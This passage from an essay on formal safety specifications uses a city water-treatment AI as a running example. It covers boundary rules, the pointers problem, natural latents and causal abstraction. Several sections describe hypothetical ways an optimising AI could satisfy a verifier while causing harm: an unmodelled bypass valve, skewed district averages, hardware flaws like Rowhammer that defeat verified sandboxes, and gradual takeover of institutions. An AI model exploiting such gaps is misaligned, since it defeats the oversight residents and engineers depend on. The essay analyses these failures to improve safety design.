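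Both models use the same variables. The model with the boundary predicts the woman's behaviour from what she perceives and decides, so it does not predict her collapse. A model with an extra arrow from the water to her liver does predict it, so the gap between their predictions widens. Conversation does not change the gap, because the first model already includes hearing.

### Seven cases

Violence counts as a boundary violation, as intended, because a stab wound changes a body in ways that no model of perceiving and deciding would predict. Dalrymple sees no fundamental difference between contact and sound, so a noise loud enough to cause injury also violates the boundary, while ordinary speech does not. Enclosing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably counts too, even if nobody touches them, because the model predicts that people can walk to nearby streets.

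Under a boundary rule, a pandemic also counts as a violation, as intended, if the AI releases the virus. If the virus arises naturally, the answer depends on whether the rule forbids the AI from crossing boundaries or requires it to minimise crossings by anyone or anything. Dalrymple's replies suggest a prohibition, since he says withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not a violation. However, Kolly and Segerie report that the approach could ensure people don't die of violence or pandemics, which would require the AI to act against threats it did not create. An AI with that task would need far more power than one that only has to avoid causing harm.

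Cancer usually arises inside the boundary, so the rule does not cover it, though it would apply to a tumour caused by arsenic in tap water, because the cause came from outside. Kolly and Segerie add that using the system to prevent cancer deaths would probably conflict with preserving the boundary. That seems acceptable for a rule meant to exclude catastrophes rather than cure diseases.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a February 2024 dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple (davidad) says that under a plain boundary rule, a patient who consents to surgery could not stop an overzealous protector from blocking the scalpel. He hopes for "boundary protocols" that would let people open their boundaries, and calls Critch's vision of them strictly superior to his own, but he does not see how to work out the mathematics.

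Critch's 2022 post offers a possible starting point. Two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, open their membranes to exchange DNA. Critch says that this crossing is not a violation if it follows Bailey's decision rule, meaning the function that takes Bailey's internal state, actions and perceptions and gives the next internal state and action. But a patient who signs a consent form is following a decision rule whether or not the surgeon lied to get the signature, so the exception would have to distinguish between these cases.

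Poisoned tap water raises the same difficulty, because the residents drink it voluntarily. An exception for whatever people choose to let in would excuse the poisoning. Dalrymple's prediction test gives the intended answer without the exception, but clean water also changes the body in ways that have nothing to do with perception, as do coffee and fluoride. He therefore gives each boundary "operating conditions", a range of inputs that count as normal. Evan Miyazono, who helped organise workshops on boundaries, asked in a comment on the dialogue which toxins one can feed someone, and in what amounts, before it becomes a violation, and could not think of a single convincing rule. At the plant, the drafters would need a table of safe doses for each substance, much the same as they would have needed without any theory of boundaries.

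The rule mostly fails to block persuasion, because words enter through the senses just as the model predicts. Dalrymple calls this a weak point and suggests a separate rule to reject any action that human-level AI supervisors can interpret as a message with nontrivial meaning. Like a fixed list of messages, this would rule out AI advisers.

Dalrymple also says that eliminating all of a person's food sources without touching their body would "almost surely" not pierce the boundary, so the boundary rule alone does not ensure that people survive. The plant's AI could cut off the whole city's water without crossing any resident's boundary. Dalrymple therefore adds a handful of constructive goals, including clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere, which are themselves a short list of outcomes.

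### Institutions

Giving institutions boundaries too might cover some of the missing cases. Destroying a farm would then violate the farmer's property, even though it touches nobody's body. In the dialogue, Dalrymple agreed "to first order" that he mainly means the boundaries around humans, with some weight for animals and plants and perhaps for nations and institutions.

Institutions fit the mathematics less well than bodies do. A water company has an inside (its staff, files and procedures) and channels to the outside, such as phone lines and inspections. But the AI that runs the plant is already inside, so it could gradually take over every decision the company makes without anything crossing the company's boundary. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way throughout an economy, with every institution's boundary intact.

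### Whether a boundary rule can be sufficient

A commenter on Lakin's compilation doubted that any finite set of rules could ensure humanity's survival. In the commenter's example, an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it, and then stops maintaining it. Everyone dies, though the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft and so a violation. This reply works only if the boundary includes contracts and the AI made one. Dalrymple's constructive goals handle the case more directly, as long as they still apply when the maintenance stops.

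Another commenter, on Lakin's post about safety, argued that patching the definition would not protect anyone from a clever AI that wants to hurt them, because the AI would find holes that people cannot. For example, it could harm a man called Steve by creating and hurting minds he cares about, without telling him. The commenter was mainly worried about a future AI that carries out humanity's collective wishes and turns out to want to hurt Steve. They thought boundaries might still be useful against other dangers.

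The argument is weaker against Dalrymple's plan, in which a verifier checks each plan before the AI can act on it, because an AI cannot use persuasion to get around a correct proof. But the proof shows only that a plan satisfies Q, and an optimiser searching through plans may well find one that satisfies Q and is still terrible. A third commenter suspected that any precise definition would either leave easy ways to destroy a person or forbid so much that it became unworkable. Nobody has proved this, but the cases of food and surgery show both problems in the current definition.

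Another difficulty, which Lakin acknowledges, is that real blankets leak, since viruses get in and brain waves get out. Critch's definition allows for this by being approximate, and Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, replaces the yes-or-no blanket with a strength between 0 and 1 at each point in space. A verifier would still need a limit on how much leakage to accept, and a limit in bits would be a poor one. Whether a glass contains cyanide is at most one bit of information, while a breeze on the skin may carry thousands of harmless bits.

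### Choosing whose boundaries count

Chlorine kills bacteria partly by damaging their membranes. If every living system's boundary counted, the plant would commit billions of violations an hour by killing bacteria as intended. Designers therefore have to specify whose boundaries the AI must respect, because the mathematics of blankets does not determine this.

Miyazono gave harder examples, such as when a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own and whether euthanasia always violates one. Property rights and the sovereignty of communities, he noted, also depend on local law and custom. He saw this flexibility as partly an advantage because developers could build systems that match the boundaries the law already protects. Critch suspects that living systems that have to coexist tend to develop respect for boundaries as a standard, and thinks there may be a theorem showing this, but he calls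 the idea speculation. Even if he is right, people would have to settle the disputed cases themselves. It is probably easier to agree on a list of whom to protect than on a list of everything that could go wrong, at least if the first list contains only living humans.

### Finding boundaries in a model

A world model built from chemistry and fluid flow has no variable for a resident. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot pick out the person in such a model. A Markov blanket in the usual sense is a fixed set of variables. A person who moves in response to events will be in different places in different runs of the model, so no fixed set of variables always describes that person and nothing else. The modeller can avoid this problem by starting with variables for people, but then the blanket is no longer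 needed to find them.

John Wentworth, another researcher, replied that the variables can be more complicated functions of the physical state, such as "the temperature of her skin, wherever she is". Demski accepted that the original argument had assumed too much, but pointed out that variables defined this way may no longer fit neatly into a causal model, which Critch needs to distinguish inputs from outputs.

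Another way to locate agents is to intervene. Google DeepMind (2022) proposed defining agents causally as systems that adapt their behaviour when the effects of their actions change. Lakin suggested using this kind of causal discovery to find the people whose boundaries an AI should respect.

Little formal or experimental work on boundaries as a safety property has appeared since 2024. Two workshops were planned for that year, and the one on mathematics turned largely to control theory. The closest thing to an experiment is Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), which looks for agents in unlabelled data from a small simulation. The program groups variables that carry information about one another, then tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the test fails, the program repeats the process with fewer groups.

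The program quickly merged agents that interacted or shared resources into a single agent. It also treated separate agents as one if they behaved identically, and it tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. A city's residents interact constantly and share a water supply, and the variables that matter most in a poisoning, such as the level of a rare toxin, rarely change before one occurs. Zarncke says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data, and notes that observers cannot look inside humans to get the measurements the method requires.

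## Finding a human concept inside a model of the world

A program that could identify every resident in the city's data would still have to determine which of them the water had poisoned. In the earlier toy model, the modeller simply declared a variable for the number who fall ill. A detailed physical model has only concentrations, pressures and perhaps molecules, and "poisoned" would be a label for an enormous, irregular set of their arrangements. Cyanide, lead and botulinum toxin have almost no chemistry in common. A chemotherapy patient has a cell-killing drug in the blood, and whether that counts as poisoning depends on who put it there and why. "Alive" is also hard to define in borderline cases, since surgeons sometimes stop a patient's heart for an hour and then restart it.

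### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's explanation is that such concepts belong to people's own models of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) represents a person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. Most variables in that model are latent, because people infer trees, neighbours and other people's happiness from light and sound. Utility depends on the true values of these variables, not on what the person believes about them. For example, a resident wants the neighbours to be healthy, and merely believing that they are healthy doesn't satisfy that want. The pointers problem is to specify which variables, if any, in the world or in an AI's model of it correspond to the person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

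In Wentworth's main example, an AI tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. A few pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. In other worlds, a genocide takes place in an obscure country but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so the person ranks those worlds as highly as peaceful ones. From these rankings, the AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

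The plant's AI could learn the same lesson from the staff. If they reject every simulated month in which the hospitals fill up, it learns to avoid full hospitals, but not a toxin that takes ten years to cause cancer. Asking the staff to rank valve settings instead of outcomes wouldn't help much, because they can't work out the combined effect of 720 decisions. Some of the AI's actions may also involve things they have no concept of, just as premodern thinkers had no concept of genetic engineering.

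The link between a person's variable and the world can fail in several ways:

- The variable may have no counterpart. Someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy. City officials in the 1840s, many of whom blamed cholera on foul air, might have banned "miasma", and an AI could have complied by perfuming the sewers.
- The person may never estimate it. People fill in the details of their models only when they need them, so they can care about the health of strangers they will never think about. Their choices then give no clue to how much they care.
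- The data may not determine it. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. At the plant, two months could produce identical sensor readings although hundreds of people fell ill in only one of them.

Wentworth describes the result as a dilemma, because an AI that reasons with the human model inherits its mistakes, but the variables people care about may not be defined in a better model. He thinks the conceptual difficulty lies in pointing to those variables rather than in the values themselves. This supports Dalrymple's view of where the hard part is, but it also reduces the advantage of specifying only catastrophes, because a ban on poisoning needs a pointer just as a theory of value does. Some advantage remains because a ban needs only a few pointers, and its drafters can pick the ones that are easiest to establish.

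In later replies to commenters, Wentworth separated this problem from the narrower question of whether a matching structure exists. If an AI has an internal structure that matches a human concept, people could in principle construct a pointer to it, but they don't yet have one. A neural network trained on the city's records may well contain a quantity that rises when people are poisoned. The drafters would still have to find this quantity among billions of numbers and make sure it doesn't track hospital admissions instead. This difficulty is closely related to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

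### Ontological crises

A pointer into a model also lasts only as long as that model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for when an agent replaces its ontology and its old goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

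The best-known illustration is *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online AI safety encyclopedia. It poses the problem of writing a program that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. The entry defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons. Much of the difficulty comes from finding diamonds inside whatever model of the world the program ends up with. None of it comes from the complexity of human values, because the goal is so precisely defined.

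If the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, they might write a program that can only consider hypotheses in which the world is made of indivisible atoms. When the program sees evidence of nuclear physics, the simplest hypothesis left is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the program's sensors. The program would then try to make diamonds in the nonexistent world outside this computer.

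A program that can adopt nuclear physics also needs a way to tell whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, still counts as carbon. Arbital's definition includes it, but a definition that treats atoms as indivisible doesn't settle the question. The water plant could have the same problem without any new physics. Its first model might track "chlorine" as a single number, and a better one might separate free chlorine, chloramines and the by-products of chlorine reacting with organic matter. Someone then has to decide which of these the old limit covers. The choice matters to dialysis patients, because chloramines can damage their blood at levels that are safe to drink.

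A prohibition can also fail without anyone noticing. Take the condition "for every resident, the intake of each toxin stays below the safe dose". If the new model represents water and tissue but contains no objects of type "resident", a verifier will find no resident above the limit and approve every plan. The drafters can guard against this by requiring the model to contain about a million residents. A partial omission is harder to spot, for example if the new model leaves out only the commuters.

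### De Blanc's map between two models

Defining goals by sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what the designers care about. He proposes translating the goal automatically, using a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. If U gives the utility of each old state, then U(φ(s)) gives the utility of a new state s. The map may also return probabilities over old states instead of a single state.

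To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, φ and a reverse map φ⁻¹, that let each model stand in for the other. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions for a given action, the maps should satisfy:

T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ

T₀ ≈ φ T₁ φ⁻¹

Read from right to left, the first line translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the action's effect there, and translates the result back. The maps should also preserve what the sensors would show. De Blanc's program searches for the maps with the smallest total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

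He tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and then discovers there are five. The agent can step left or right, sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. The best map from ten runs matches the new right end to the old one, so the agent still heads there.

The same numbers apply to a simple version of the plant. Suppose contamination has four levels, the AI can raise or lower it one level at a time, and the sensor detects only the cleanest and the dirtiest. The specification forbids levels 3 and 4. When a better model with five levels replaces this one, de Blanc's map translates the ban as follows.

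| New level | Matching old level | Probability that the old rule forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, almost equally likely | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

There is an even chance that the ban covers new level 3. The method worked well in the corridor because the goal was at one end, where the sensor could identify it, but a safety limit often lies in the middle. Cautious drafters could forbid new level 3 as well, but each revision would then rule out more plans. The method also treats confusing two harmless levels as seriously as confusing a harmless level with a lethal one. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. Research on maps between causal models has since developed the idea further.

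### Natural latents

Instead of repairing a condition after each change of model, the drafters could choose concepts that any good model is bound to contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is possible. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. For present purposes Alice is the city's engineers and Bob is the AI. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

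Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation, which has the same form as the condition for a Markov blanket, means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions, since the details of two well-separated chunks of the gas are independent once you know the temperature, and you can find the temperature by measuring either one. At the plant, X₁ and X₂ could be water tests from the north and south of the city, and Λ could be which of two reservoirs the water comes from.

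The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The "if" part holds because each test reveals the reservoir, so the tests share this information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must include the reservoir. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either the northern or the southern test as his variable, so Alice's variable must be computable from either test alone.

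Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. If Bob's variable misses mediation by ε_med bits and Alice's misses redundancy by ε_red bits, then knowing Bob's variable leaves at most this much uncertainty about hers:

ε_med + 2ε_red bits

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias that is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the bias determines which side that was to within about 0.12 bits. For the plant, suppose each water test identifies the reservoir correctly 99% of the time and the two reservoirs are equally likely. Then ε_red is about 0.08 bits, and if Bob's mediation is exact, the bound is 0.16 bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the theory, left open whether a low number of bits also means that some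 function gives the right answer with high probability. It does for a yes-or-no variable, because the error rate is at most half the number of bits, so at most 8% for the plant.

That is a weak guarantee for a rare catastrophe. If the contaminated reservoir has a one-in-a-million chance of being open, the total uncertainty about whether it is open is about 0.00002 bits. A translation that always answers "clean" leaves no more uncertainty than that, so even a bound of 0.001 bits would be worthless. The drafters could avoid this problem by testing the conditions on simulated months, half of them contaminated, as long as both models make the same predictions about those months.

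Agreement on predictions is a demanding assumption, since a city might well employ an AI precisely because it predicts better than the engineers. Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems are not always robust when the two models' predictions agree only approximately. The theorem also concerns a fixed probability distribution, but the AI can change the distribution by acting on the world. If it tampers with the southern tests, their results no longer give information about the reservoir.

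There is also a looser kind of natural latent, called stochastic, which is easier to find in data. In an example from the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), temperature affects both whether your mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Both signs show only which side of some threshold the temperature is on. Once you know whether the mirror is fogged, checking for goose pimples adds almost no information about the temperature, but you still don't know its exact value. Similarly, engineers who compared two symptoms of poisoning might learn whether the dose was enough to make people ill, but not how large it was.

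The 2025 post tried to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one exists with comparable errors. The proof contained a mistake that nobody could repair. In August 2026 Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof, developed with AI, in which the errors grow by a factor of at most 1,771, and other contributors soon reduced the factor to 96. With a factor of 96, total errors of 0.01 bits could grow to almost one bit, the most information that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result much more useful.

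### Which catastrophes are easy to translate

The proof that Bob's variable determines Alice's assumes only that her variable is redundant and that his is a mediator. Redundancy is therefore the condition for drafters of a ban to check, and they can do so by asking whether two separate parts of the world would each reveal the concept.

Mass death does well on this test, because hospitals, mortuaries, employers and phone companies would each notice if thousands of people died. So does the loss of the water supply. For a single person, pulse, breathing and brain activity nearly always agree about whether someone is alive, except in intensive care and in the minutes around death. An outbreak of acute poisoning shows up in both emergency wards and water samples. Slow lead poisoning does badly, since a child's slightly lower test scores have many possible causes and a blood sample taken years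 later may look normal. The hidden genocide does worst, because it leaves hardly any trace elsewhere in the world. The method therefore works best for catastrophes that people would notice anyway, and worse for the hidden ones that an AI under pressure to satisfy a condition has most to gain from.

Some words also include a judgement. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) points out that Wentworth and Lorell mostly use examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely anything as fuzzy as friendship or goodness. One commenter on the post grouped "contamination" with "pest" and "honesty", as words whose meanings include the idea that the thing is good or bad. Two chemists can agree on how much fluoride is in the water and still disagree about whether the water is contaminated. Another commenter suspected that "chair" is not a natural concept, because chairs share only their suitability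 for one person to sit on. Poisons are likewise grouped by what they do to people, although that is at least a physical effect. "Manipulated" is the hardest of the outcomes to specify, and it also looks harder to translate than any of these words.

### Searching a learned model

Drafters could look for the concept "poisoned" in a world model that an AI has learned, or they could build a model in which it is a declared variable. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) argues for the first approach. It says the best ways of summarising the world are a feature of the world itself, so capable AI systems should arrive at many of the same concepts as people. It also argues that an AI's knowledge of the world should be in a consistent format, because the AI's planning and habits all draw on it. Researchers who worked out that format could read all of the knowledge at once. They could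 then keep the world model, discard the rest of the AI and train a new decision-maker to pursue a goal defined in the model's terms.

A theorem supports the idea that there is something to find. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also gave an algorithm for extracting it. The algorithm offers the agent a series of either-or goals, and the option it pursues each time shows which one is more likely to succeed. The error in each recovered probability is at most:

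√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n is the greatest number of steps in the goals, and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate. With n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5, and at most 0.0002 for an event with probability one in a million, which is 200 times the true value. As Richens and colleagues note, an imperfect agent need not learn about rare transitions. The AI could run the plant well for years and still have a poor model of contamination. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it does not cover hidden variables such as a resident's health.

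Early evidence on how language models store knowledge was mixed. The 2023 post reports an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model gave the new location when asked about the tower, but it did not mention the tower when asked about Rome, though it should have if it kept all its facts about Rome in one place. One commenter added that a learned model may contain several rough matches for a human concept and leave others out, depending on how the AI was trained. People would then have to influence the training as well as inspect the resulting model.

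Asking the model questions is not a reliable way to check a match either. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. A model could pass a toxicology exam and still apply "poisoned" in ways no toxicologist would.

### Building the model by hand

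Another commenter on the 2023 post preferred using specialised AI modules to help people build a world model that people understand. The builders would then discard the modules and train a new AI only on simulations from that model. This is close to Dalrymple's plan. "Poisoned" would be a declared variable in the model with a written rule for when it applies, so nobody would need to search for it, and toxicologists could check the rule before the AI made its first decision.

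The drawback is that a model people can read may predict badly, which is the other half of Wentworth's dilemma. The officials who believed in miasma could have declared it as a variable and written a clear rule for it. De Blanc adds that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. A declared variable still has to match what happens in real bodies, but toxicologists can dispute a written rule, which they can't do with an unlabelled number in a network. For a water plant, where the chemistry and hydraulics are well understood, the built model seems better. For an AI that has to deal with a whole society, nobody has a readable model that predicts well enough, so searching a learned one may be the only option.

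Both routes require more work every time the model changes. After retraining, a learned concept may have moved or split, so the drafters have to find it and test it again. In a built model, they can see which conditions use a variable they have replaced, but they have to rewrite each one, settle the new borderline cases and have the result audited. The plant can put off most of this work by freezing its model for the 30 days and returning to manual operation if scientists discover a new toxin on day 12, but an AI that runs for years can't do that.

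Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who express their theories in natural latents can expect their concepts to carry over to later theories. For the plant, this favours a condition such as "no more than 50 deaths" over "chlorine below 4 milligrams per litre", because deaths will remain recognisable in almost any future model of the city. But a verifier can use the condition about deaths only if the model represents how a valve setting eventually affects people's bodies.

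## Connecting high-level descriptions to low-level mechanisms

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposes formalising "bridging relations" between levels of abstraction to connect words like "deaths" and "safe water" to pumps and valves. People could then write a specification in high-level language and trace each word down to physical phenomena.

A bridging relation states which low-level states count as a given high-level state. It is a set R of pairs (x, a), where the low-level state x ∈ X counts as the high-level state a ∈ A. At the plant, x could be a list of flows and chlorine levels, and a could be "safe" or "unsafe". If every x counts as exactly one a, the relation is a function, usually written τ. A state whose chlorine level is too close to the limit for the sensors to resolve might count as both, and then the relation returns the set {safe, unsafe}.

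The relation only classifies states. The high-level model must also correctly predict what happens when the AI acts, and the theory of causal abstraction provides a test for this.

### Two routes to one prediction

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) starts with two causal models of the same system, one detailed (low-level) and one coarse (high-level), and connects them with two maps. The map τ turns each low-level state into a high-level state, and ω turns each low-level intervention into a high-level intervention.

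There are then two ways to predict the high-level result of an intervention i. One is to carry out i in the detailed model and translate the outcome with τ. The other is to translate i with ω and carry out the translated intervention in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if both routes always give the same probabilities:

τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)] for every i in I

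P_L[i] is the probability distribution over low-level outcomes after intervention i, and P_H[ω(i)] is the distribution over high-level outcomes after the translated intervention. I is a stated list of interventions. Mathematicians draw the two routes as the sides of a square and say the square commutes when both routes give the same result.

Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level one, so that nobody reasons about actions that are impossible to carry out. The map ω must also preserve order. If the AI can set the dose and then also close a valve, the coarse model can't treat the second action as undoing the first. (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) drops the order requirement.)

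Their example of a failed abstraction is total cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and their trials gave conflicting results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk, so no equation that contains only the total can correctly predict the effects of both.

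### The plant's chlorine in two models

Here is a version for the water plant, with invented numbers. The detailed model has three variables. The feed F is the chlorine that the pumps add, in kilograms per hour. The flow Q is the water passing through, in thousands of cubic metres per hour. Dividing F by Q gives the dose in milligrams per litre. Impurities use up 1 milligram per litre, so the chlorine that remains to protect the water in the pipes, called the residual, is:

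residual = F/Q − 1 (or 0 if that is negative)

The high-level model has two variables, dosing (low, normal or high) and water safety (safe or unsafe). Its only equation makes the water safe exactly when dosing is normal. The bridging relation maps a dose between 1.2 and 5 milligrams per litre to "normal", and a residual between 0.2 and 4 to "safe".

| Hourly command | Dose (mg/l) | Residual (mg/l) | Intervene, then abstract | Abstract, then intervene |
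|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg into 10,000 m³ | 2 | 1 | Safe | Dosing is normal, so safe |
| 10 kg into 10,000 m³ | 1 | 0 | Unsafe | Dosing is low, so unsafe |
| 60 kg into 10,000 m³ | 6 | 5 | Unsafe | Dosing is high, so unsafe |

The last two columns agree for every combination of feed and flow, because the residual is between 0.2 and 4 exactly when the dose is between 1.2 and 5. The square therefore commutes, and a verifier can check 720 hours of dosing in the two-variable model without any chemistry calculations.

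This depends on the AI setting the feed and the flow together. The command "add 20 kilograms" gives a dose of 2 if 10,000 cubic metres pass through and a dose of 1 if 20,000 do, so the command alone has no single high-level translation. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes the same problem in an election. Its detailed model has 99 voters, and its coarse model replaces them with vote totals for three groups of 33. Running an advertisement translates easily, but it isn't clear what forcing a single voter to say yes would mean in the coarse model. The paper therefore allows interventions only on the advertisements.

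### The bypass valve

Suppose the plant also has a bypass, a pipe that engineers use during repairs to carry river water around the treatment works. The detailed model includes it, but the high-level model doesn't. On a hot afternoon when demand is high, the AI keeps adding 20 kilograms of chlorine to 10,000 cubic metres of water and opens the bypass, which lets in another 8,000 cubic metres of untreated water.

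On the first route, 20 kilograms is now spread over 18,000 cubic metres, which is 1.11 milligrams per litre. The residual falls to 0.11, and the water is unsafe. On the second route, the dosing station still adds 2 milligrams to each litre that passes through it. That counts as normal dosing, so the high-level model predicts safe water. The routes give different results, and a verifier that uses the high-level model would approve a whole month of unsafe water.

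Adding a variable for whether the bypass is open would not fully fix the high-level model. With the bypass open, 20 kilograms leaves a residual of 0.11 and 40 kilograms leaves 1.22, but both count as normal dosing at the station, so no rule based only on "normal dosing with an open bypass" can be right about both. The square commutes again if the drafters instead add the bypass flow as a number and calculate the dose from all the water that enters the mains. This makes the high-level model a little more like the detailed one, and after enough repairs of this kind there would be no reason to have two models.

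The other way to repair the model is to let it return a set of possible outcomes. For normal dosing with an open bypass, it predicts {safe, unsafe}, and the verifier approves a plan only if every outcome in the set is safe. The verifier correctly rejects the plan with 20 kilograms, but also rejects the one with 40, which would have been safe.

### Sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues build this second repair into their definition of a "sound abstraction". Their version uses probabilities. With sets in place of probabilities, it says:

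a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

Here x is the current low-level state, f gives the next low-level state, a is the bridging relation, and g gives the high-level model's predictions. The left side is the high-level description of what happens in the detailed model. The right side is what the high-level model predicts from the high-level description of the current state. The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right, so the high-level model must include everything that can happen, though it may also include things that can't.

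If the high-level model predicts no catastrophe, the detailed model contains none either. But the high-level model may also predict a catastrophe that is impossible. The city then loses a useful plan, but nobody is poisoned, so Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate the AI's possible effects where feasible.

Containment also carries over from one hour to the next, so drafters who establish it for a single hour have established it for all 720. But the predicted sets can widen over time. If the range of possible contamination grew by just 1% an hour, it would be about 1,300 times as wide by the end of the month, and the verifier would probably reject every plan. Dalrymple acknowledged this risk when he told a commenter on his 2023 list that bounds that are sound but too loose would keep the plan from ever leaving the secure computer. He pointed to a technique called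 interval Markov decision process (MDP) abstraction, which divides a continuous range of states into finitely many cells and gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from each cell to another.

Soundness doesn't show that the bridging relation is right. In the worked example, water with a normal residual counts as safe even if it is full of arsenic. An abstraction built on that relation can still satisfy the containment condition, which only requires the high-level model to predict the label correctly. Toxicologists have to judge whether "safe" is the right label.

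### Interventions that nobody listed

The bypass was easy to catch because the detailed model contained it. Comparing two models reveals any intervention that one has and the other lacks. But if neither model includes the city's forgotten connection to a factory's cooling system, the square still commutes for every listed intervention, and the AI may find the connection's valve. Causal abstraction relates one model to another, so only inspection and experiment can show whether the detailed model matches the city.

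Rubenstein and colleagues point out that none of their worked transformations would remain exact if they allowed larger sets of interventions, so an abstraction is valid only for a stated set of interventions. This is a minor problem for scientists, who generally choose their own interventions and know what they are. It is much more serious for a specification, because a capable AI searching for good plans will consider any action available to it, including actions outside the stated set that its designers never thought of.

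Stricter definitions help only partly. Beckers and Halpern calculate ω from τ so that modellers can't choose it to suit themselves. On their definition, opening the bypass translates as doing nothing, because the valve belongs to no high-level variable. The coarse model therefore passes only if opening the bypass leaves the high-level outcome unchanged. It changes the outcome, so the model correctly fails. But the definition leaves out any intervention that has no translation, as with the single voter. Suppose the high-level variable is the average residual across ten districts. Setting the residual in one district has no translation, so it isn't tested. An AI could then put 10 milligrams per litre in one district and none in the other nine, and the average would still be a healthy 1.

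Computer security has cases of this problem. Programmers usually assume that a stored bit changes only when software writes to it. In some memory chips, however, reading one row of cells many thousands of times in quick succession disturbs the charge in the next row and flips bits there, an effect called Rowhammer. The programmers' model omits this effect, so the square breaks. Dalrymple and colleagues report that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs may have been correct, but they were about a model in which the hackers' actions had no such effects. The same limitation applies to Dalrymple's plan to run a powerful AI inside a formally verified computing environment. He cites HACMS, a US military research programme, as a demonstration that unhackable software isolation is possible, but such a demonstration covers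 only the attacks that its model of the hardware can represent.

A sceptic could extend the argument to software in general. The plant's AI is on a network, and any computer that receives its messages may have an undiscovered flaw. A message that triggers the flaw is an intervention, perhaps on another city's pumps, and its effects are not in any model. A sound world model would apparently have to include every unknown flaw in every connected machine.

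Dalrymple and colleagues describe two techniques that help here. One is to build what they call provably compliant systems from verified components, starting with simple sensors, actuators, memory devices and processors. Each component comes with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these components into larger systems and base the proofs for those systems on the component proofs. This would remove many flaws from the plant's own equipment, but it would not make the residents' phones or the hospital's computers more reliable.

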